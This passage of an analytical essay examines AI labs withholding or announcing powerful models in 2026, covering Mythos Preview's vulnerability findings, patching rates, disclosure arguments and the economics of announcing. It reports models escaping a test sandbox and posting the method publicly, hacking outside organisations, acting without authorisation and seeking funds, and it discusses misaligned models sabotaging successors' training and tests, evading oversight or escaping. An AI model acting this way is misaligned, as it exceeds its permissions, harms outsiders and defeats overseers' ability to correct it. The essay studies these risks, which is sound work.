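On 12 June the government, citing national security, barred anyone who was not a US national from using either model, and Anthropic withdrew both from all customers. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

### The head-start argument

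Anthropic's main justification was that defenders needed a head start. Carlini and colleagues think attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if labs release models carelessly, but they expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Security specialists once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and fuzzers did, but defenders now rely on them.

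The arrangement borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers warn a vendor privately and publish after a deadline, as Project Zero does. The deadline prevents the vendor from keeping the report quiet indefinitely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May gives the usual convention as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. For the flaws it had recorded as hashes in April, Anthropic promised to publish the underlying documents within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting each one.

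Project Glasswing kept the private warning and the waiting period, but a model is harder to disclose than a flaw, because a partner that has repaired 100 flaws doesn't know how many more the model could find. Anthropic also set no deadline for releasing Mythos Preview or explaining why it hadn't. It promised only to report on the project within 90 days, and it published first results on day 45. The deadline that mattered was the day somebody else would have a similar model, which Anthropic could only guess.

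The decision-maker is also different. A researcher who reports a flaw to Apple normally has nothing to sell Apple. Anthropic owned the tool that created the danger, chose who could use it for defence, and planned to charge them once the free credits ran out.

The head start works only if defenders find the flaws that attackers would later find, and repair them first. Anthropic and its partners did find flaws, but their time for repairs may have been shorter than the original estimate of 6 to 18 months, which would probably have been enough. OpenAI was reportedly close behind, and Anthropic's own public release came after about two months. From then on, defenders' lead over anyone using Fable 5 depended on its filters.

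### How many flaws people repaired

The best results came from organisations that repaired their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 security flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that Mozilla's security advisory credits Claude with only three CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of security flaws. The two numbers don't necessarily conflict, because one entry can cover several bugs and a company may not request an entry for every bug it finds in its own code. But an outsider can look up the three entries much more easily than the 271 fixes.

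By 22 May Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic published these counts, which are the partners' own, in an update but didn't say how many of the flaws the partners had repaired. It did report that a recent Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

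Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Security firms or Anthropic's staff then checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, including 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) that were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

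In September, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, went through Anthropic's public list of its findings. He counted 202 fixed flaws out of the 26,153 that Anthropic claimed to have found, or 0.8% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). From this, news outlets reported that under 1% of the flaws had been fixed. The arithmetic is right, but most of the 26,153 were candidates that nobody had yet checked, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The fixed share of the flaws that Anthropic had reported is much higher.

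| Open-source flaws | Serious flaws only, 22 May | All flaws, Garrity's September count | All flaws, Anthropic's dashboard on 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 2,298 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 202 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 14.2% | 8.8% | 12.4% |

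The September figure for reported flaws leaves out 247 that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches when its detailed list showed 202. The higher number would put the patched share of all candidates at 1.6%. None of the columns includes the partners' 10,000 flaws, so "under 1%" does not describe the results of the whole project.

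Even the most favourable row counts against the head-start argument. From 7 April to 2 November, maintainers patched about three of these flaws a day. At that rate, they would need another four years to patch the rest of those Anthropic had already reported. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic says it misses some patches that maintainers make without an advisory, and many of the reports were recent. But the people who check reports and write patches can't keep up, and a longer wait before release would help them only if there were more of them or they worked faster. Anthropic's $100 million in credits mostly paid for use of the model, while its $4 million in donations went to organisations that help with checking and patching.

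Slow reporting also has a drawback. Garrity found that 18 flaws had been patched before Anthropic told the maintainers about them. In those cases Anthropic's work was redundant, and other people could evidently find the flaws.

The number of attacks might be a better test than the number of patches. In August, the podcast Open Source Security (2026) discussed Garrity's finding that reported flaws had risen sharply in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited had not grown. We would expect this if the head start was working, but also if the danger had been exaggerated or if attackers hadn't yet got hold of strong enough models. The figures also exclude undetected attacks.

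### The charge that withholding is marketing

People accused OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 of advertising their models' power to customers and investors by calling the models too dangerous to sell. According to The Decoder, Simon Willison, a software developer and commentator, called Anthropic's claim "a great way to build buzz" but thought the company's caution was probably warranted.

Critics have tried to show that the model was less exceptional than Anthropic implied. In one independent test, all eight open models tested, which anyone can download, identified one of the flaws featured in Anthropic's announcement. One of the eight used only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, or fragments of text. Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview.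 If a cheap open model can find the same flaw, withholding Mythos Preview doesn't protect the software that has that flaw.

How damaging this is depends on how much help the small models had. Finding a flaw in a short passage of code that someone has already picked out is much easier than searching an entire operating system for it. Carlini and colleagues describe running Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. To match this, a small model would have to search the same code and separate the real flaws from its false alarms.

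Another criticism concerns an experiment in which Anthropic measured whether a model could turn known Firefox bugs into working attacks. It gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox 147 and ran five trials starting from each group, 250 in all. The model had to copy a secret file by attacking the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Anthropic had removed the browser's other defences, so a successful attack would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer.

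Mythos Preview achieved full control in 181 trials and partial control in 29 more. Opus 4.6 had produced working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, and Anthropic included this contrast in its launch material. The system card adds that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had since patched. Anthropic repeated the experiment without those bugs. It published the percentages only in charts, so the figures below come from an unofficial transcription, *Section 3*.

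| Model | Any success, all bugs | Any success, two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 84.0% (full control: 72.4%) | 85.2% (full control: 4.4%) |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | 12.0% |

The first row agrees with the counts in Anthropic's launch post, since 181 is 72.4% of 250 and 210 is 84.0%. So the critics are right that full control fell below 5%. Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, then improved on its own earlier score and overtook Opus, but Mythos Preview still made at least partial progress about seven times as often as Sonnet, so some accounts are wrong to say that Sonnet did better than Mythos Preview. The experiment shows that Mythos Preview is very good at recognising and exploiting the weakest point, but not that it could take over Firefox from almost any bug, as a reader of the launch figures might have assumed.

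The severity ratings have also come down. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers know better than a contractor whether an attacker could ever reach a piece of code, though they may be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos, and one proved to be a vulnerability. Anthropic's launch announcement featured a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had missed five million times, but Carlini and colleagues say it wasn't critical and would be hard to exploit.

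The best evidence on the other side comes from people who don't sell the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can carry out a long attack from start to finish on simulated networks. According to Anthropic's May update, the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulations. The system card describes similar work by outside testers, including an attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But according to the card, the simulated networks had weak security and no active defenders, and at that stage the model failed in a simulation of industrial control systems.

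Mozilla is a partner, so it isn't entirely disinterested, but it had to fix the 271 flaws and had little to gain from inventing them. Its chief technology officer for Firefox said the team had found no kind of flaw that people could discover but the model couldn't. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said that AI-generated security reports had gone from obvious rubbish to something worth reading within about a month. He was speaking of AI tools in general, so his remark supports Anthropic's warning about where the technology was heading more than its claims about one model.

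The evidence makes it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at combining flaws into complete attacks as a primary reason for the limited release, and the outside tests support the claim that it had this skill. However, the launch material presented several results in the most impressive way, and the qualifications were only in the technical documents.

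Even if the danger was real, Anthropic may also have had commercial motives for withholding Mythos Preview. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* suggests two. Anthropic was short of computing power and had already been limiting customers' use at busy times, so it probably couldn't have served an expensive new model to everyone. It may also have wanted to keep rivals from studying the model. Anthropic states explicitly in the system card that its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, didn't require it to withhold the model. The decision was therefore voluntary, and no published rule shows how much of it was due to safety. The GPT-2 case is easier to judge because copies appeared within months, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can run Mythos Preview without its safeguards to see what a full release would have done.

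### OpenAI's statements on Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026 and made a more cautious kind of announcement when it slowed the release of Astra. It couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its safety rules. As far as is publicly known, nobody had leaked this first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI chose to tell Axios before other news outlets.

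Anthropic had announced specific findings that outsiders could eventually check. OpenAI announced that it was uncertain, which is hard to prove wrong. Still, the statement gave network defenders an earlier warning than waiting for certainty would have. It also gave attackers very little information, so it was less of an information hazard than a list of operating systems with unpatched flaws.

On 18 August OpenAI went further and said it was pausing some work on its models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities ran ahead of safety. He also told a journalist that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes pursued aims their developers didn't intend. OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules too, most of which dated from 2023. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said in a 186-page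 report that its own most capable models didn't require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there.

Readers couldn't tell from the statements whether OpenAI's models were more dangerous than Anthropic's or whether OpenAI was being more careful, though they could easily have concluded either. The two companies were applying different rules to models that outsiders couldn't compare, while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra had indeed reached the critical level, and two days later it began giving selected organisations a version with restrictions on hacking.

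On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' summary of the report, in internal tests Astra had sometimes done things it wasn't authorised to do.

This danger differs from the one that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, even if the same model can pose both. Banks and software vendors can prepare for criminals who use a model to find flaws, but they can do much less about a model that exceeds its instructions on its developer's own computers. Anthropic had this problem too. During a test, an early version of Mythos Preview broke out of a closed computer system, as a researcher had asked, and then posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked for. Anthropic admits in the system card that it hadn't understood how risky these early versions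 were when it first let its staff use them. Cancelling a public release protects customers from such behaviour, but the company's staff may go on using the model, and the public learns about that only if the company or somebody inside it says so.

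## The public's claim to know

People give four arguments for why labs should say more about models that only their own staff can use. Each supports disclosing different information to a different audience, so a company can accept one and reject the others.

All four appear in some form in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 AI Futures Project essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The essay defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance that a company will train one before 2030. He expects the company to keep it secret for some months, with only the leadership, the security staff and a few teams knowing what it can do. He thinks the leaders would fear a public backlash and faster competition, and might privately fear being shut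 down.

### People exposed to a risk

One argument is about fairness to the people in danger. Its first premise is that anyone who exposes others to a serious risk owes them a warning, unless the warning would do more harm than good. The second is that a model can endanger people outside the lab before it is released. If both are true, a lab may owe people a warning about a model they have never heard of.

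Most people accept the first premise in other industries. A factory owner who stores explosives beside a school can't justify keeping that secret just because the pupils aren't his customers.

The second premise became much easier to defend in July 2026. OpenAI said that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company, during an evaluation. A week later Anthropic announced that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, according to OPB's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). An unreleased model carried out one of the three intrusions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic said that labs test a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". That is a good reason to test, but it also means that a lab can't be sure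 a test won't harm outsiders.

People who receive a warning can protect themselves, for example by checking their computers for intruders. They can also object, and they may have a right to do so even when they cannot protect themselves.

How much a lab owes them depends on the size of the danger and on whether it knows who they are. A lab can't notify the whole world every time it starts a test, but in the banking example the lab knows the vendor and can tell the company at once. The three hacked organisations mainly needed to know that a model had entered their systems, when it did so, and what it did. They didn't need to know how well the model performed at anything else, so this argument supports a private message to a few people more often than a public announcement.

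### Lawmakers who don't know what exists

The democratic argument for disclosure is that elected representatives, not companies, should decide how much danger a company may impose on the public, and representatives can't make that decision about a capability they don't know about. Laws also take months or years to pass, so if lawmakers learn of a capability late, any rules will come even later.

Members of Congress responded quickly once Anthropic disclosed the three intrusions. Less than two weeks later, on 10 August 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a letter to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories complained that Anthropic's models had hacked "unsuspecting companies" without Anthropic knowing. They noted that the company had not released the logs, and they wanted to know whether it had been negligent.

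In his second letter, Casar listed further questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether anyone had warned the company beforehand and how one of its models had tried to obtain funds. He also asked about times when models used inside the company had acted outside the environments meant to contain them, and which of these Anthropic had reported to a government body, an affected party or the public. If the company had not volunteered the basic facts, Congress would probably not have known what to ask.

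Anthropic briefed officials about Mythos Preview before announcing it, and a lab could argue that briefing officials confidentially is enough. But the company decides whom to brief, and it may choose people likely to agree with it. Kokotajlo predicts that a lab with a secret AGI would tell the White House for this reason. If an employee later exposed the project, a president who already knew about it and had agreed to protect it from China would treat the employee as a traitor. This is speculation about motives, but it shows why telling the president is different from telling Congress.

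Kokotajlo also compares such a lab with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. A lab that cites foreign spies as its reason for secrecy should ask whether the spies already know, because if they do, its silence mainly keeps the news from the public and their representatives.

### Mistakes that insiders miss

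Outside experts might catch errors that a lab's own staff overlook. The argument needs three premises:

1. The few people who assess a secret model will make mistakes that they are badly placed to notice.
2. Outsiders who saw the evidence would notice some of them.
3. Mistakes about a very capable model can be costly and hard to reverse.

Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for working out whether a secret AGI can be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. They would have to judge, for instance, whether a well-behaved system was only pretending, and whether to accept a less powerful system whose reasoning they could monitor. They would also have good reasons to want to conclude that everything was fine, since they had approved the work. Kokotajlo estimates that openness would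 bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to these problems. The range is a guess, and more people won't necessarily find proportionally more mistakes.

Some evidence supports the second premise. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low. The evaluator METR had no complaint about how the company presented its evidence, but said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. METR also gave weight to evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released. It recommended a larger staff survey with more finely graded answers. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

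The July incidents are a different kind of evidence, because one lab's disclosure led a rival to discover its own failures. Anthropic found its three intrusions by going back through old test runs. The AI commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the company had not noticed them until the events at OpenAI prompted it to look. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the three organisations affected might have waited much longer to learn of the intrusions.

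This argument asks more of a lab than the first two, because an expert can't check a bare statement that a model exists. Kokotajlo suggests that labs give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use internally. He also wants labs to publish their best internal test scores once a model passes an agreed level, along with a "safety case", a document explaining why the company believes it isn't endangering the public. Employees could criticise the safety case publicly without asking permission. (He also recommends a set of transparency proposals that he had already written with the policy writer Dean Ball.)

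Giving 10,000 people access would also carry risks. Outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, when Anthropic had given access to only about 50 organisations. The researchers in Kokotajlo's scheme would use the model remotely, without receiving a copy. That is safer than publishing it, but a criminal would still need only one researcher's password to use it. A lab could reduce the danger by blocking some requests, but this would make the model harder to study.

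### The power of a small group

The last argument is about the power a secret model could give a lab. If the model is far better than any other at research, hacking and persuasion, the people who control it have an advantage over everyone else, including their own government. Others can't resist an advantage they don't know about. If nobody should hold so much unchecked power, however good their intentions, then the lab shouldn't keep the model secret.

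Kokotajlo used to hold nearly the opposite view. He thought openness would make companies race harder, and that the best defence against bad people seizing power was for good people to build AGI first. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that even good people will be tempted to abuse the power. For example, a project's leaders might worry that they would stand trial for their reckless decisions once they gave up control. They could ask their AI how to avoid that or, at the extreme, use it to take over the government.

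Nothing on record suggests that any present model could do this. In the nearest real example, which is much milder, Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview for at least two weeks after its announcement while CISA, the government's cyber defence agency, could not. That advantage lasted even though it was public knowledge. Disclosure lets other people object to a company's power and prepare for it, but the company still has the model. Anyone mainly worried about power should therefore want wider access or legal limits as well as announcements.

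### Why keeping a model inside leaves much of the danger in place

Withholding a model prevents the public from misusing it, so a lab might answer all four arguments by saying that it has chosen the safe course. But Stix and colleagues' 2025 report on internal deployment describes two dangers that don't depend on release. A lab may lose control of its research by handing it to a misaligned system, and a company may build up power that nobody outside detects.

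The first danger could arise when a lab uses model A to write code and training data for its successor, model B. If model A has an aim that its developers didn't intend and haven't noticed, it could write data that gives model B the same aim, or weaken the tests that would have revealed the problem. When the lab tests model B before release, the results would look good because model A influenced them. Keeping model A from the public would not prevent this.

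Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company expects the danger of sabotage by a misaligned model to apply first to systems used extensively inside AI companies, because these could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their safety. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, after the July incidents, Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and extended its monitoring to most other uses of AI agents by its staff. Some of those uses evidently had less monitoring before then.

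AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in about June 2026, recommends that labs not delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It argues that what comes next will largely depend on who controls the model that automates AI research, or on that model's own aims. By the time a truly dangerous successor is ready for release, it may be too late to stop it. The successor might appear safe when it isn't, outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrain it, or escape. The company would also face great pressure to release it because it would be so useful.

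On this view, delay also does harm. The public falls further behind what the labs can do and has less time to react. Safety researchers outside the lab work with weaker models, and fewer people have the best tools. The post therefore concludes that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos Preview soon after training it.

The post also gives the case for delaying release. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, although its effect over one to five years is less clear. Biological weapons may call for more caution than hacking because defence is harder, but a model can also refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering many defenders. Public release lets rivals use the model for their own AI research or train on its answers, which the post calls plausibly the biggest drawback. Delaying a release could also be a step towards slowing internal use. The post's recommendation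 is tentative, and its author is "far from confident" that laws which delay release do more harm than good.

The post is right that delaying a release doesn't make a model's internal use any safer. The case for releasing Mythos Preview at once is weaker. Maintainers were already struggling to repair the flaws that a few dozen organisations were finding with it, and giving criminals the same tool in April would have made the maintainers' position worse. The post also says little about announcing a model without releasing it, though announcing Mythos Preview this way prompted finance ministries and central banks to act within a day or so. Still, most people find out what a model can do when it is released. If a lab postpones the release, the public loses that source of information, and the lab has more reason to describe the model some other way.

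### How long the gap has been

Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists, but he gave no data. Few cases can be used to check this, because companies usually publish the date of an announcement but not the date their staff began using the model.

| Model | First used inside the lab | Disclosed | Released | First use to disclosure |
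|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Not established | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 (full version) | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, after a leak on 26 March | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations only | 42 days, or 30 to the leak |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | By 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | No plans to release | At least 30 days |
| Astra (OpenAI) | Not established | August 2026 | 3 September 2026, to selected organisations | Unknown |

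The disclosure and release dates in the table are all documented, but only Mythos Preview has a documented date of first use. For Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic has described only in outline, 15 July is the last day the company's risk report covers. Staff may have started using the model much earlier.

Mythos Preview's 42 days is about half of Kokotajlo's minimum. His guess was about the typical case, so one shorter example doesn't refute it. He was also counting from when a capability first exists, which may be some time before a lab lets its staff use the model. The leak may also have hurried Anthropic.

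Longer gaps could easily arise under the present system. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and the August report's coverage ended a month before publication. If staff started using a new model the day after one report's coverage ended, and the next report appeared six months after the first, the public would learn of the model about seven months after its first use, well within Kokotajlo's range. Anthropic can publish updates about individual models between reports, which would shorten the wait.

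### Model 2

The August report is the best example so far of a lab describing a model that it does not intend to release. Anthropic disclosed that it had a model, Model 2, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which was already restricted to trusted partners. Staff used both models heavily to write code, run AI agents and generate data. The company told Axios that it trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of them.

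Readers also learned roughly how strong the model was. Anthropic said that the improvement was noticeable but smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Zvi picked out two figures. On an index that combines many tests, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, which he equates with about a month of ordinary progress. On a measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it did much better:

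| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Zvi suspects that the index underrates Model 2, because Anthropic may have trained it for internal work rather than general use. He presumes it is several releases ahead of other models for such work. That goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic said only that the jump was smaller than an unusually large one, so it may have been modest. The older Mythos Preview also beat Mythos 5 on the research measure, so a difference of a few points may not mean much.

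In the report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. Much of its reassurance depended on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight unnoticed. According to Zvi, the company conceded that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. He had been sceptical of such reports, but Anthropic won him over by revealing so much that it didn't have to.

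The report still left out why Anthropic was keeping Model 2 to itself, so Zvi had to guess. The model might be too specialised or too dangerous to sell, or its release might help rivals. If it is merely specialised, few people outside Anthropic need to think about it, but if it is too dangerous to sell, the people exposed to that danger have a claim to hear why it is safe enough for heavy use inside the company.

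The report's three main threats were misalignment, automated research and chemical or biological weapons. Hacking was not among them, which is strange for a report about a model stronger than Mythos 5, since Anthropic had restricted the Mythos models largely because of their hacking ability. The assessment of misalignment covered only the dangers of present models. The report describes Model 2 as one of many exploratory models but doesn't disclose how many others are as capable, or who may use them.

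Readers can miss even what a report includes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that most journalists missed the most serious disclosure in the 186-page report. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. Most of the coverage led with the misalignment rating. A company can truthfully say it disclosed something even if almost nobody read it, so a lab that wants people to know about a failure should put it in the summary.

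### Alarm without remedy

Some people doubt that the public benefits from knowing. If a lab announces that an unreleased model can hack banks, customers can't fix the software. They can worry or withdraw their money, which could harm a bank that nobody has attacked. Employees' warnings in November 2026 about powerful unreleased models left most readers in a similar position, because the warnings mentioned few dangers that anyone could guard against.

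This is a good objection to vague warnings, but it applies less to a statement that tells people what to do, such as installing an update or ringing a relative back before sending money. People who can't protect themselves directly can still ask their representatives for a law, change supplier or, if they work for a regulator, summon the banks. They also keep the right to object to the risk. We would not accept the same argument for silence from the factory owner, even if the families near his explosives couldn't afford to move house.

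People who raise this objection underestimate how much timing matters. On day 0 of the banking example, nobody has a repair and the finding may be wrong, so a public alarm would do little good. By day 30, the vendor has repaired one flaw and there are precautions the banks can take. The lab can warn the vendor first and the public once there is something useful to say, provided it sets the date of the public warning in advance and doesn't wait for a moment that suits it.

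### False alarms

People may also start to ignore warnings if they hear them often. Early findings are often uncertain, so a lab that published every one would often be wrong.

Some false alarms are worth tolerating. Suppose a bank receives ten warnings a year, and on average one is real. Acting on a warning costs the bank $1 million, and a successful attack would cost it $20 million. Acting on all ten costs $10 million and prevents $20 million of damage, so the bank should keep responding even though nine in ten warnings are false. But its staff may stop after five false alarms, and then they will probably miss the real one.

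The GPT-2 case gives a rough idea of how serious the problem is. Little came of the dangers OpenAI warned about, yet seven years later American financial officials acted within hours of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview. One doubtful warning had not stopped them from listening to a better-supported one. We don't know how they would react to monthly warnings.

Labs can limit the damage by stating how confident they are and by publishing a correction when a warning proves wrong. Kokotajlo's idea of publishing scores once a model passes a level fixed in advance would help too. Readers would know that the rule had prompted the announcement and would have less reason to suspect the company of seeking attention.

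### Whether private oversight would serve as well

A company can accept that someone outside it should know about a new capability without accepting that the public must. Independent reviewers could read everything, including details that would help attackers or rivals, and tell the company when it was wrong.

Anthropic (2025) gave METR the passages it had blacked out of the public version of a pilot report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. An internal team assigned to challenge the report also reviewed the redactions. According to Anthropic (2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, has been able since April 2026 to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers.

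These powers are mostly optional. Zvi notes that the trust had not asked for an outside review of the August report, even though that report introduced Model 2. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 of the policy requires a review only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". Under version 3.4, the first condition is met only if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is advancing at double its previous rate, plausibly because of automated research. A lab could use a very powerful model for a long time before meeting either test.

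Compulsory private review would largely answer the argument about mistakes, since a few well-informed experts with full access may find more than thousands of people reading a summary. It would help lawmakers less, unless the reviewers also reported to them, and it wouldn't warn the organisations whose computers a model might enter. It would limit a company's power only if the reviewers didn't depend on the company for their appointment, access or income.

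It also matters what reviewers may say afterwards. METR published its doubts about the February report, so anyone could compare them with Anthropic's conclusion. If a confidentiality agreement had prevented that, METR could still have told Anthropic that its evidence was too weak, but nobody else would have known if the company had ignored the advice.

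## What silence and announcement tell competitors

A lab that tells the public about a model also tells its rivals, and competition gives it reasons both to speak and to keep quiet.

An announcement can attract customers, investors and researchers who want to work with the best models. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent ranking that both companies cite, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A company that has just fallen in such a ranking has an obvious reason to mention a stronger model it is testing.

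When a leading AI lab announces a powerful new capability, it can lose part of its lead, and rivals may hurry and test their own models less carefully. Economists have worked out which companies in this position should be expected to speak and which to stay silent. Other researchers have modelled how knowing a rival's position affects the safety of a race.

### Why buyers distrust silence

The basic result in economics about disclosure is called unravelling. If disclosure is free and people believe it, they take silence as a sign of bad news, so everyone discloses except those with the worst news.

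Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains this with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing but may not lie. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number, even if there are no competing sellers.

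Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal facts but can't misreport them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by revealing everything. Milgrom also has in mind a company trying to persuade its regulator.

To apply the idea to AI, suppose investors know that 60% of labs are weak and worth 0, 30% are moderate and worth 50, and 10% have made a breakthrough and are worth 100, but can't tell which labs are which. If no lab disclosed anything, investors would value each at the average, 25. A lab with a breakthrough can get 100 by announcing it, so it does. The labs that are still silent are now worth 16.7 on average, so a moderate lab also does better by announcing and getting 50. Only the weak labs are left, so investors value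 any silent lab at 0.

Labs often don't meet the conditions for this. Grossman assumes that anyone can check a claim afterwards at no cost. Buyers can count apples, but they can't check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because it isn't clear what "best" means. Mathematicians could check the proof in Anthropic's August result on the Riemann hypothesis, but a statement that an unreleased model is a lab's most capable yet is more like the doctor's claim. Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, but outsiders don't have a list of a lab's unreleased models.

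Investors may also be unsure whether the lab itself knows what it has. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller who finds that the product is poor can stay silent and pass for one with inconclusive results, so some information always stays hidden. If half of all labs in the example above hadn't finished testing, most silent labs would have nothing to report yet, and investors would value silence at 15.6 instead of 0. Labs often haven't finished testing in the first weeks after a discovery.

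### When an announcement costs more than it earns

Unravelling can also stop because disclosure is costly. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia analysed the effect of a proprietary cost, which is what a company loses when its disclosure helps its rivals. If the cost is the same whatever the news, only companies with good enough news will disclose it. Investors then can't assume the worst about a silent company, because it may have fairly good news that wasn't worth the cost of announcing.

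For an AI lab, the cost of disclosure probably rises with the importance of the news. Rivals learn little from hearing that another lab has caught up with them, but a lot from hearing that it has solved a problem they had given up on. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that disclosure costs a moderate lab 5 in lost future profits and a lab with a breakthrough 110.

| Kind of lab | Share of all labs | Worth | Cost of announcing | Left after announcing | Value if silent |
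|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.3 |
| Moderate | 30% | 50 | 5 | 45 | 14.3 |
| Breakthrough | 10% | 100 | 110 | −10 | 14.3 |

Moderate labs announce, while weak labs and labs with a breakthrough stay silent. Out of 100 labs, 60 are weak and 10 have a breakthrough, so the 70 silent labs are worth 1,000 together, or an average of 14.3 each. Investors who pay 14.3 for each silent lab pay the right total but misprice every one. The chance that a lab has a breakthrough rises from one in ten before any announcements to one in seven if it stays silent.

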